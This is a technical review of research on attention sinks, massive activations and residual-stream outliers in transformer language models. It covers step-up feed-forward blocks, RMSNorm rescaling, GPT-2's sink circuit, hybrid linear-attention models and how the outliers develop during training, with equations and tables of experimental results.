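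Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. In tests of seven models, between 98.40% and 99.93% of vocabulary items did so in first position, but the same items rarely did at later positions. In LLaMA2-7B, only 113 of 32,000 items failed to develop them in first position. The exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings are still close to their initial values.

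Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested the role of the mask by stopping a token in the middle of a text, at index 10, from attending to anything before it. The token became a sink. Llama models encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so a token that attends only to itself goes through the same computation as it would in first place. In these models, a token therefore becomes a sink because it has not mixed with others, which is usually the case only for the first token. This also explains why a text that repeats one token has massive activations at every position, since averaging identical values gives the same value.

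Li and colleagues describe the difference in terms of variance. Later tokens receive an average of several values, and averages vary less from text to text than single values do, so the attention output of the first token stands out as unusually variable. To test this, they took the attention output $o$ of the token at index 10 and stretched its deviation from the mean value vector $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu+\lambda\,(o-\mu)$$

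As $\lambda$ increased, the token became a sink. Multiplying all of $o$ by $\lambda$ did not have this effect, so increasing the vector's norm is not enough to create a sink.

This helps explain why an unmixed token is easy to pick out, but not why nearly all first tokens set off the same response. High variance means that these tokens differ from one another, yet they must also share some component that the next block has learned to detect.

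Li and colleagues also trained models with 152 million parameters that normalize each head's output, which evens out the size of the outputs across positions. Sinks largely disappeared, and validation loss fell from 2.781 to 2.742. This result fits the general idea but is slightly hard to reconcile with the earlier control, in which changing only the size of the output made no difference.

Full stops and line breaks seem to reach the same state because, like the first token, they attend mostly to themselves. According to Sun and colleagues, their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of learned gains in the early layers, so their vectors are unusually long after RMSNorm, which leads many heads to put most of their weight on the token itself. This explanation looks incomplete, because in LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, although later ones start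 from the same embeddings.

### An amplifier that squares its input

The massive activations appear abruptly, in one or two early blocks that Sun and colleagues call step-up blocks. In LLaMA2-7B this is the feed-forward block of the second layer out of 32, and in Qwen3-8B it is that of the seventh layer out of 36. Let $h$ be the normalized input to the block, and let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. The output in dimension $k$ is

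$$F(h)_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\;\mathrm{swish}(g_i\cdot h)\;(u_i\cdot h)$$

In LLaMA2-7B, swish leaves its input almost unchanged on the tokens that develop massive activations. Without swish, every term is a product of two linear functions of $h$, and the sum becomes a quadratic form:

$$F(h)_k\approx h^\top S_k\,h,\qquad S_k=\tfrac12\big(U_k+U_k^\top\big),\qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,g_i u_i^\top$$

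In the few dimensions that end up with massive activations, one eigenvalue of $S_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If $\lambda_\star$ is that eigenvalue and $s_\star$ its unit eigenvector, then

$$F(h)_k\approx\lambda_\star\,(s_\star\cdot h)^2=\lambda_\star\,d\,\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s_\star$. The last step holds because a normalized vector has length $\sqrt d$, once the gains count as part of the weight matrices.

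LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions. An input pointing in a random direction has a $\cos^2\theta$ of about 1/4,096, so the output is about $\lambda_\star$. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gives an output 1,024 times as large. The affected dimensions also have nearly the same $s_\star$, which explains why they become large together and why the ratio between them is almost fixed at the ratio of their eigenvalues.

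In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the assumption about swish in six models and found it roughly true only in LLaMA2-7B. The output vector of swish is 81% as long as the input vector in that model, compared with 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The squaring does not require this assumption, however. Mao and colleagues prove that when one input dimension takes a large value $x$, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. Swish maps large negative numbers to nearly zero, so each intermediate neuron contributes either a term in $x^2$ or almost nothing.

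In LLaMA2-7B, neurons 10411 and 7890 dominate this fixed vector. Li and colleagues separately identified neuron 7890 by its exceptionally large weights and traced its output to dimension 2533, one of the model's two dimensions with massive activations. Their agreement is good evidence that the amplifier is real, since the two groups used different methods.

The normalization just before the feed-forward block also contributes. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear at layer 7. Shi, Wang and colleagues found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) that the first token's output at that layer is concentrated in dimensions with large gains, so its vector is longer than the other tokens' when it enters the feed-forward block. The feed-forward block still does most of the amplifying.

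SwiGLU makes this amplification efficient, but large activations and sinks can form without it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with other kinds of feed-forward block. With an older design that does not multiply two projections, the largest activation was 3,369, close to the SwiGLU model's 3,818. With a single linear layer as the block, which cannot square values, large activations built up gradually over several layers and reached only 688. But the sink rate was 58.9%, higher than the SwiGLU model's 46.0%.

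### Plateau and cancellation

After the step-up block, the massive activations stay nearly the same size through most of the network. The residual stream carries them forward, and the intermediate blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions.

Near the end of the network, one or a few step-down blocks cancel the outlier values by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of the 31st layer does this alone, while in Qwen2.5-14B four blocks do it together. Unusually large quadratic forms occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks, so the cancellation apparently relies on the same kind of amplifier as the step-up. Without the cancellation, the outlier values would dominate the final normalization and leave little of the information that the model needs to predict the next token.

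### A key that barely depends on the text

Between the step-up and step-down blocks, every attention block receives a normalized copy of the token. Suppose a token in a 4,096-dimensional model has values of 2,600 and 1,500 in two dimensions and 0.2 in all the others. Before applying its gains, RMSNorm turns the two large values into about 55 and 32, and each 0.2 into about 0.004. If all the token's values were 0.2, each would become 1.

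Almost everything that distinguished the token from others is now negligible. The ratio of the large values is also nearly fixed, so different tokens with massive activations become nearly the same vector. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states of such tokens vary before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

The key matrix $W_K$ then receives an input with only a few entries that matter. If $C$ is the set of those dimensions, the key is approximately

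$$k\approx\sum_{i\in C}\tilde{x}_i\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the part of $W_K$ that multiplies dimension $i$. The keys of sink tokens therefore lie in a subspace that usually has one or two dimensions, while a head in LLaMA2-7B has 128. The other 126 or so are available for the keys of ordinary tokens. In a head with a sink, most queries lie closer to the fixed sink key than to ordinary keys, so the sink gets a high logit whatever the text says. In other heads, the queries align better with ordinary keys.

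Sun and colleagues support this last step with a two-dimensional projection of one head of each kind, made with a method that can distort distances. Li and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the sink's key with the main direction of the query matrix for each head in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B. In heads where the two were closely aligned, nearly every query had a positive dot product with the sink's key.

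### The head-dimension test

If a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from other keys, smaller heads should have fewer sinks. Sun and colleagues tested this by training models with different head sizes.

| Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 32 | 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| 32 | 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
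| 512 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 128 | 32 | 10.3 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 16 | 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |

With 32 heads, the sink rate rises from 4.1% at 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% at 128. But smaller heads also give the model less attention capacity. The last three rows control for this by keeping the number of heads times the dimensions per head at 4,096, as in the standard model, and the sink rate still rises with head size.

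Head size seems to affect the sink rate beyond its effect on model quality. Models with small heads may be worse, and poorly trained models tend to have fewer sinks, so Sun and colleagues' results for a standard model trained at half the usual learning rate are a useful comparison. It has the same perplexity as the model with 512 small heads, 10.7, but a sink rate of 31.8% instead of 11.0%. The number of heads matters too. With 32 dimensions per head, going from 32 to 128 heads raises the sink rate from 27.9% to 41.1%. The test supports the geometric explanation only indirectly, because Sun and colleagues did not report how well the small heads separate the two kinds of key.

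### A single number that can weaken the sink

Most of this account comes from inspecting weights and hidden states, but Mao and colleagues also intervened on a running model. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the step-up block is the second layer's feed-forward block. On one text of random tokens, dimension 894 of the block's input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other dimension was below 2 in magnitude. At the other tokens, dimension 894 was between about −0.8 and 1.0. Mao and colleagues call this dimension the massive activation gating channel.

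They first fed the block random numbers, with the largest one moved to dimension 894. The output had massive activations, but it had none when they moved the largest number to dimension 0 or 1742 instead. The block therefore responds to a large value in dimension 894 even when the input is random.

They then ran ten ordinary sentences through the model and overwrote only this number, at the first token. The first token's share of attention in the next layer was normally 0.89. When they set the number to −7.5 or lower, that share fell to about 0.46 and the massive activations disappeared. A pure square would respond the same way to 8.8 and −8.8, but swish blocks the negative side.

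However, the attention share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upward, including zero. The first token therefore remains a sink without its large value in dimension 894, so other dimensions must be able to sustain the sink. A strongly negative value can weaken it, but these results don't show that this channel alone creates it. Even a share of 0.46 is above the average of 0.29 that the first token would receive in a ten-token sentence if a head spread its attention evenly. That average is as high as 0.29 because early tokens have few others to attend to.

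Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in each of the six models, at a different position in each. In three of them, it works in the negative direction. Mao and colleagues do not explain why training settles on one particular dimension.

### GPT-2's different circuit

Unlike Llama, GPT-2 (2019) adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding and a learned constant, or bias, to its queries. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, arises from these parts.

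The query bias $b_Q$ adds a term $b_Q\cdot k_j$ to the attention score between two tokens. This term depends only on the token receiving attention, so a token for which it is large attracts attention from every query. The first token's term is large because the first layer's feed-forward block turns its position vector into one with extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, and the key weights and query biases in later layers are strongest for those same dimensions.

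Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part at a time on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first token.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
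| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme dimensions | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 0.563 |

The fourth row shows how GPT-2 differs from Llama. When the first token gets the second position vector instead of its own, it still attends only to itself, but the sink almost vanishes. So in GPT-2, the lack of mixing with other tokens is not enough to create the sink, and the first position vector triggers it. The remaining steps are similar in both models. An early feed-forward block writes extreme values into a few dimensions, and keys in later layers pick them up.

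Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that none of the three components is necessary for sinks in general, since other models form sinks without query biases, without position vectors or without feed-forward blocks. A change that removes the sink from one model may therefore fail to remove it from another.

### Secondary sinks

In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found sinks that start in the middle of the network rather than in an early layer. In DeepSeek-14B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, certain tokens behave normally until layer 22. The feed-forward block there turns their hidden states toward the direction of the first token's and makes them orders of magnitude longer. These sinks can occur anywhere in a text, usually on tokens with little meaning.

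These secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers and draw less attention than the first token. They are stronger and last longer when the feed-forward block writes a longer vector. Wong and colleagues took the main directions of variation among 250 such tokens and fed them into the block one by one, and the block mapped them all to the same sink direction. A feed-forward block can therefore map quite different inputs to one sink direction, and the tokens need not have been isolated from the start.

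Secondary sinks appear in the layers where attention to the first token is weakest. Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for this weakness, but so far the evidence is only that the two occur in the same layers. Secondary sinks are common in Qwen models, especially after extra training on mathematics, but absent from CodeLlama and several other model families.

### Models that mix linear and softmax attention

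Hybrid models use softmax attention in only some layers, so we can use them to test whether massive activations exist to create sinks for softmax attention. If so, the activations should be largest just before those layers.

Su and colleagues found that in hybrid models with one softmax layer in every 12, the sink token's largest activation peaked immediately before the softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases, for five kinds of linear attention at two sizes. Ordinary tokens often peaked there too, but their peaks averaged at most 1.5 times the highest earlier value in the same stretch of layers, compared with 1.9 to 28 times for sink tokens.

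The cycle can happen within two layers. Su and colleagues tracked a single dimension of the sink token in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Layer 11 wrote a large value to that dimension, later tokens attended to the sink in layer 12, and layer 12 then added a value of the opposite sign.

When softmax layers are closer together, the cancellation comes later. In the same type of model, activations between two peaks averaged 18% of the lower peak's height when one layer in 12 used softmax, 27% when one in six did and 78% when one in three did. In an ordinary transformer, where every layer uses softmax, the peaks merge into the long plateau that Sun and colleagues described.

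Su and colleagues also trained 24-layer models with a single softmax attention layer at layer 4, 12 or 20. The peak moved with the softmax layer, although the peak was weak at layer 4 and strongest at layer 20. This is the study's best evidence that softmax attention causes the peaks, because only the position of the softmax layer changed.

Output gates support the same conclusion. Gates on the softmax layer greatly shrink the peak. Removing the linear layers' existing gates made it only moderately larger, even though this changed many more layers. The raised stretches between the peaks also remain in gated Qwen3.5 models with up to 397 billion parameters.

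Su and colleagues tested whether the peaks matter to performance by editing the first token's hidden state in six trained hybrids, without changing any weights. One edit used values recorded in a normal run to keep the largest dimensions from falling between softmax layers. With this edit, mean accuracy on four tests of finding information in a text rose by a relative 1.1% to 12.6%. The reason is unclear, since only linear layers read the token between the peaks.

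The other edit set the four largest dimensions to zero at the input of every softmax layer. Mean accuracy on ten tasks fell by between 21.9% and 63.6% in relative terms, depending on the model. Averaged over the six models, it fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell most on retrieval. On the hardest test of finding a hidden string in a long text, it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, while on questions about everyday physics it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%.

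In two of the models, Su and colleagues deleted four random dimensions instead, and accuracy stayed close to normal. They also deleted the largest values again while keeping the RMSNorm divisor fixed, so that the other dimensions did not grow. Much of the drop in accuracy remained. The large values therefore do more than shrink the other dimensions, which makes sense if the sink's key comes mostly from the large values.

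## How a large residual dimension rescales the rest through RMSNorm

In the hybrid models that Su and colleagues edited, the largest values did more than shrink the other dimensions. Qiu and colleagues, however, argue that this shrinking is the main function of residual sinks. In their hypothesis, called outlier-driven rescaling, the outlier shrinks the other dimensions by raising the divisor that all dimensions share.

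### A bound on the output

Let $h$ be a hidden state with $d$ dimensions, of which one, dimension $k$, is an outlier. Three quantities matter:

- $r=|h_k|/\lVert h\rVert_2$, the outlier's share of the vector's length
- $G=\max_i|g_i|$, the largest gain
- $\varepsilon$, the outlier's relative gain, so that $|g_k|\le\varepsilon G$

The bound is then

$$\mathrm{RMS}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big)\;\le\;G\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2r^2}$$

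To prove it, let $u=h/\lVert h\rVert_2$, so that the squares of $u$'s entries sum to 1 and $u_k^2=r^2$. Since $\mathrm{RMS}(h)=\lVert h\rVert_2/\sqrt d$, the $i$-th output is $\sqrt d\,g_iu_i$, and the mean square of the outputs is

$$\sum_i g_i^2u_i^2 \;=\; g_k^2r^2+\sum_{i\ne k}g_i^2u_i^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2G^2r^2+G^2(1-r^2)$$

Taking the square root gives the result. The appendix by Qiu and colleagues mistakenly defines $u$ as $h$ divided by its root mean square, which would make the squared entries of $u$ sum to $d$ instead of 1. The proof works if $h$ is divided by its Euclidean length.

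The outlier shrinks the total output only because its gain is small. If $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is $G$ whatever the size of the outlier. With equal gains, RMSNorm always produces an output of the same overall size, and a larger outlier only takes a larger share of it. A gain close to zero removes nearly all of that share after normalization, so the total output shrinks.

A falling upper bound doesn't prove that the output falls. But this bound is exact when all the other gains equal $G$, and most of them are close to 1 in the model discussed below.

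### An example with 2,048 dimensions

Suppose 2,047 dimensions have size 1 and a gain of 1, while the outlier has size $a$ and a gain of 0.004. RMSNorm multiplies each ordinary dimension by $1/\sqrt{(2047+a^2)/2048}$.

| Outlier's size | Ordinary dimensions after RMSNorm | Outlier before its gain | Outlier after its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 0.04 |
| 45 | 0.71 | 31.9 | 0.13 |
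| 100 | 0.41 | 41.2 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 44.1 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 45.2 | 0.18 |

The outlier has little effect until it is about $\sqrt d\approx45$ times as large as the other values. Well beyond that, doubling it roughly halves everything else but barely changes its own output, because no entry can exceed $\sqrt d$ before the gain. As the outlier grows from 100 to 200, the ordinary dimensions fall from 0.41 to 0.22, while the outlier's output rises only from 0.16 to 0.18. The change therefore reaches the next block almost entirely through the other dimensions.

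### Small gains on the outlier's dimension

The gain of 0.004 comes from a hybrid model with 24.6 billion parameters, whose attention already has output gates to suppress massive activations. Dimension 304 of its residual stream is consistently larger than the others, and the largest activation in the model is 1,960. Qiu and colleagues found that most of the RMSNorm gains were close to 1, but the gain for dimension 304 differed from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004. Because the model has 2,048 dimensions, the RMSNorm output for dimension 304 can't exceed about 0.18 in magnitude at that gain.

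Two variants of the model fit the same pattern. In one, a learned multiplier before RMSNorm scales dimension 1326 by 7.19, and the gain after normalization scales it by 0.06. In the other, a gate after RMSNorm does the rescaling directly, and the gain furthest from 1 is 0.73. So very small gains appear where a large value enters the normalization, not where a gate does the rescaling.

This is good but incomplete evidence that dimension 304 carries little content. A gain affects the model only through its product with the matching column of the next weight matrix, so a large column could offset a small gain, and Qiu and colleagues report only the gains. Training might also shrink the gain to limit the damage from a dimension that grew large for some other reason, in which case the small gain would be a response to the outlier and not a sign of its function.

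Some consistently large dimensions work differently. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, they found that 36 of the 5,120 dimensions had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments. Setting these to zero cut next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random dimensions had almost no effect. When they zeroed all the other dimensions instead, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the fragments.

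These dimensions contribute directly to the prediction by favouring frequent words. Macocco and colleagues also link them to high weights in the final normalization, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues found for dimension 304. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers, so they are probably not the residual sinks. A dimension's size alone does not show whether it rescales the others or carries content.

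### The two kinds of sink compared

The small gain on a residual sink corresponds to the small value vector on an attention sink. Both sinks take up a large part of a fixed total but contribute almost nothing directly.

| | Attention sink | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A few tokens, usually including the first | A few fixed dimensions, on most tokens |
| Normalization | Softmax | RMSNorm |
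| Fixed total | Weights sum to 1 | Squares of normalized entries sum to $d$ |
| Factor applied to the rest | $1-s$ | $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ |
| Why it adds little itself | Small value vector | Small gain |
| What sets its strength | The query and the keys, separately in each head | The token's hidden state, for the whole block |
| Alternative in the parameters | Learned sink in the softmax | Learned multiplier before RMSNorm |
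| Alternative with a gate | Gate on the attention output | Gate on the RMSNorm output |

Attention sinks and residual sinks work similarly, but attention sinks are more flexible. An attention sink can nearly turn off one head while a neighbouring head attends to a relevant token, whereas a residual sink shrinks the input to all the heads in a block by the same factor. Because softmax is exponential, a tenfold reduction requires raising the attention sink's logit by only about 2.3, while the same reduction through RMSNorm requires making the residual sink about ten times as large.

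The evidence is also stronger for attention sinks. Gu and colleagues trained models with an extra key whose value was fixed at zero, and that key became the sink in most heads. The equivalent test for RMSNorm would be to train a model with one dimension's gain fixed at zero and see whether that dimension becomes the residual sink. Qiu and colleagues do not report such a test.

### A precedent in image generation

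The idea predates its application to language models. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine et al., 2019) investigated blobs resembling water droplets in images generated by the StyleGAN network. Even when an image had no visible blob, its intermediate feature maps (grids of activations, each responding to some visual feature) contained one.

StyleGAN normalized the mean and variance of each feature map separately, which erased information about the maps' relative strengths. Karras and colleagues proposed that the network preserved this information by producing a strong spike in a small area. The spike dominated the map's statistics, so its size controlled the scale of the signal everywhere else in the map. The droplet was missing from perhaps 0.1% of images, and those were severely corrupted. When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization, the droplets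 disappeared.

They then replaced the normalization with one that rescales the weights according to the expected size of the signal instead of its measured size. The droplets disappeared here too, and a standard measure of image quality barely changed, at 4.39 compared with 4.40. One reason for the spike in this case is that normalization had removed information about magnitude that the network could use. RMSNorm also removes information about magnitude, in the form of the overall length of each token's hidden state.

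### When a gain could do the same job

There is an obvious objection to outlier-driven rescaling. If $\bar h$ is the hidden state without its outlier, then every ordinary output is

$$y_i=g_i\,\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{\sqrt d\,h_i}{\lVert\bar h\rVert_2}$$

If $r$ is the same for every token, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is a constant. Deleting the outlier and multiplying the other gains by that constant would then give the same outputs. A trained model would need the outlier for rescaling only if $r$, the outlier's share of the hidden state, varied between tokens.

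An outlier can have this effect even if its value is constant. Suppose the outlier in the 2,048-dimensional example is always 200, while the ordinary dimensions have size 1 on one token and 2 on another. Without the outlier, RMSNorm would turn both sizes into 1. With it, the sizes become 0.22 and 0.41, so most of the relative difference survives. A large, constant outlier therefore makes RMSNorm behave almost like division by a constant, which no choice of gains can achieve.

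How much residual-stream vectors differ in length between tokens seems to depend on the model. *FPTQuant* (2025), a paper on storing models in few bits, reports that tokens in the residual stream can have vastly different scales. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the standard deviation of GPT-2's residual stream varies little, except on the first token and the end-of-text token.

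### Evidence that the scale varies by token

Qiu and colleagues do not report how $r$ varies across tokens. In their most relevant experiment, a gate takes over the outlier's supposed function by multiplying the whole output of RMSNorm by one number computed from that output. This gate reduced residual sinks about as much as a gate with a separate number for every dimension, although it did not improve the final loss much. If residual sinks serve to set one overall scale, a gate of this kind is enough to replace them. RMSNorm's ordinary gains could already supply any constant scale, and residual sinks formed anyway, which suggests that the scale is useful because it varies across tokens. Confirming this would require measuring the gate's values on different tokens.

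Some evidence from older models suggests that the outliers themselves vary. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of BERT's outlier dimensions correlates with how often a token appeared in the training data, most strongly in the early layers for dimension 308 and in the middle layers for dimension 381. However, BERT's outliers come out of LayerNorm with its large learned weights, so this result is only weak evidence about a value that builds up in an unnormalized stream.

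In a newer model, the outliers look nearly constant. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the activations of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters into an average over all tokens and a remainder for each token. Late in training, the average accounted for a median of about 95% of the squared size of the largest 0.1% of activations in deep layers. Even a constant outlier's share can still vary, because the other dimensions can change. Some of the measurements are of inputs to feed-forward blocks, and if Cao and colleagues measured these after normalization, the values would look steadier than they are in the stream. In the example above, doubling the outlier from 100 to 200 raises its normalized value by only 7%.

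The clearest evidence of rescaling that varies by token comes from the final normalization, just before a model's prediction. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that scaling the whole hidden state at this point cannot change the loss, because normalization undoes the scaling, so the state's length does not affect the model's confidence. A model can still lower its confidence by making the state larger in a direction that the output matrix ignores, since normalization then shrinks everything else.

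In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that rescale the rest of the residual stream through normalization. These neurons are in the last feed-forward block of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. In the smallest GPT-2, they write almost exclusively to about a dozen of the 768 directions, which have almost no effect on the output. To test the mechanism, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average over many tokens, once letting the LayerNorm divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six of the rescaling neurons, it made the effect on the loss much smaller.

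Replacing an activation with its average removes only the variation between tokens, so the result is direct evidence that the scale changes from token to token. The ignored directions also play the same role as the small gain on dimension 304. However, these neurons act only at the final normalization and write to several directions instead of one persistently large dimension. They show that trained models can use normalization this way, but they don't establish that residual sinks do so in every layer.

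Another approach is to remove the varying scale and measure the effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2's LayerNorms with a constant, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. On a filtered set of texts, the four GPT-2 models ended up with losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The medium-sized model became overconfident, and disabling its three main confidence neurons no longer had any effect.

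Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models while gradually replacing every RMSNorm except the final one with fixed scaling. Validation loss rose by only 0.7% to 1.5%. In these models, scaling each token separately helps a little at most once training is well under way. But the largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and neither study tracked residual sinks, so the benefit could be greater in models where residual sinks are strong. It is also possible that rescaling matters mainly early in training, when both studies still used ordinary normalization.

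Qiu and colleagues found that clipping the outliers or replacing RMSNorm makes models worse, which shows that these changes remove something useful. But they acknowledge that they did not investigate why models need to rescale their hidden states to train effectively.

### A shared direction that sets thresholds

Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, proposes a different function for a component that nearly all tokens share, the average hidden state over a large body of text. On this account, the component keeps most feed-forward units switched off by default, and its direction matters as well as its size.

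A feed-forward unit takes the dot product of its weights $w$ with the normalized hidden state and adds a bias $b$, if the model has one. If $\mu$ is the average normalized hidden state, the unit's average input is exactly

$$w\cdot\mu+b$$

If $w\cdot\mu$ is strongly negative, the unit stays off unless a token's own content turns it on, so the constant component acts as a bias. In the middle layers of Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model, $w\cdot\mu$ is typically about 50 times as large as the bias parameter $b$. The median unit has a positive activation on only 7.6% of tokens, compared with 48% in an untrained copy.

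Tuomi tested this by removing each hidden state's component along the average direction at the input to layer 10. The share of activations above 0.5 rose from about 1% to nearly 10%. Subtracting a component of the same size along a random direction raised the share by only 0.15 percentage points.

Removing the component also shortens the hidden state, so normalization enlarges everything that remains, and this alone might activate units. Tuomi therefore ran a second test that kept the component's size for each token but changed its direction.

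| New direction | Cosine with the original | Rise in activations above 0.5 | Change in predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (component removed) | n/a | 8.45 points | 0.516 |
| Original with its entries shuffled | −0.003 | 8.40 points | 0.950 |
| Random | 0.011 | 7.78 points | 0.484 |
| Average direction from layer 18 | 0.940 | 0.27 points | 0.004 |

With a random direction, the hidden state has about the same length as before, so the normalization divisor hardly changes. The units still switched on almost as much as when Tuomi removed the component, so the component's size alone doesn't keep them off. The similar direction from layer 18 did keep them off.

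The direction of this component matters in Phi-2. A defender of the rescaling account could reply that the account doesn't imply any direction would work, since an outlier with a small gain changes the scale without adding much content, whereas a random direction passes through ordinary gains and adds noise. But noise cannot explain the result, because the random-direction control in the removal test had almost no effect.

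The swap covers only one layer of one model. The removal test gave similar results in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it raised the share of positive activations by about 30 percentage points. In Qwen, neither the RMSNorm nor the relevant units have a bias, so a change in the divisor multiplies every unit's input by the same positive number and cannot make a negative input positive. The Qwen units must therefore have switched on because they lost the component's direct contribution, apart from any indirect effect through the preceding attention block.

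Tuomi compared eight models and found thresholds of this kind in six. The other two, both from the OPT family, have a LayerNorm bias that cancels the effect.

Tuomi's measurements also suggest that dividing each token by its own scale keeps the thresholds steady. When Tuomi replaced the LayerNorm divisor in Phi-2 with its average, the variance of the component that sets the thresholds rose from 0.62 to 4.25 at layer 8. However, this benefit comes from normalization and does not require an outlier.

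### How far the two objects coincide

In Phi-2, the average direction after normalization is largely separate from the directions of the residual sink and the massive activations. Tuomi found that its cosine with each was at most 0.27 in the middle layers, so each accounts for at most about 7% of the average's squared length. The overlap grows toward the later layers, but a second measure, which gives more weight to the dimensions that vary most, showed no positive alignment. Tuomi identified the residual sink from activations and did not reproduce Qiu and colleagues' exact procedure.

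This separation does not seem to hold in general. Tuomi notes that in models with strong massive activations, the average concentrates on the same few dimensions, and cites Cao and colleagues' Qwen3 results as an example. In other work on SwiGLU models, Tuomi found that the largest entries of the average direction coincide with the massive activations. Qiu and colleagues worked with Qwen3-type models, so the objects may overlap much more in their experiments than in Phi-2.

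A dimension that is large on most tokens and keeps the same sign must also be large in the average, so some overlap in the residual stream is unavoidable. But feed-forward units receive the stream only after the gains are applied. With a gain of 0.004, dimension 304 has almost no effect on these units unless their weights for it are very large. The same average could therefore set the overall scale through dimension 304 and the thresholds through its other dimensions.

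Tuomi's swap would be a good way to test this in a model with a strong residual sink. One could move the value of dimension 304 to another dimension and give that dimension an equally small gain. If the residual sink only sets the scale, the model's predictions should barely change.

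## How the outliers grow during training

An untrained transformer has no attention sinks. They form early in training, and the massive activations on the same tokens keep changing in size long afterwards. The size of these activations depends heavily on weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each training step. Whether outliers concentrate in single dimensions seems to depend largely on the optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights.

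### When sinks appear

Gu and colleagues tracked the sink rate of their 60-million-parameter models over 20,000 training steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and became stronger as training went on. With a lower learning rate, they appeared later and stayed weaker, even when the model trained for more steps to compensate. Changing the batch size made no difference, but the sinks disappeared when the training data was cut from 5 billion tokens to as little as 50 million with the number of steps fixed.

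The training data also affects which token becomes the sink. When every training sequence began with two random tokens, the sink rate was 14.08% on the second token and 1.98% on the first. When the same token was always in the second or third position, it became the sink. Tokens in these positions can attend to earlier ones, so a token doesn't have to be isolated to become a sink.

Turning a trained model into a chat model changes its sink rate little. The rate falls by 0.17 percentage points in LLaMA3-8B and by 9.15 points in Mistral-7B, the largest drop among four models.

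### Sink rate and activation size respond to different settings

Sun and colleagues varied the training settings one at a time in their 7-billion-parameter runs. All the models used AdamW, the standard optimizer, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. The setting $\beta_2$ determines how far back that average reaches.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
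|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Half the learning rate | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Twice the learning rate | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered over time | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
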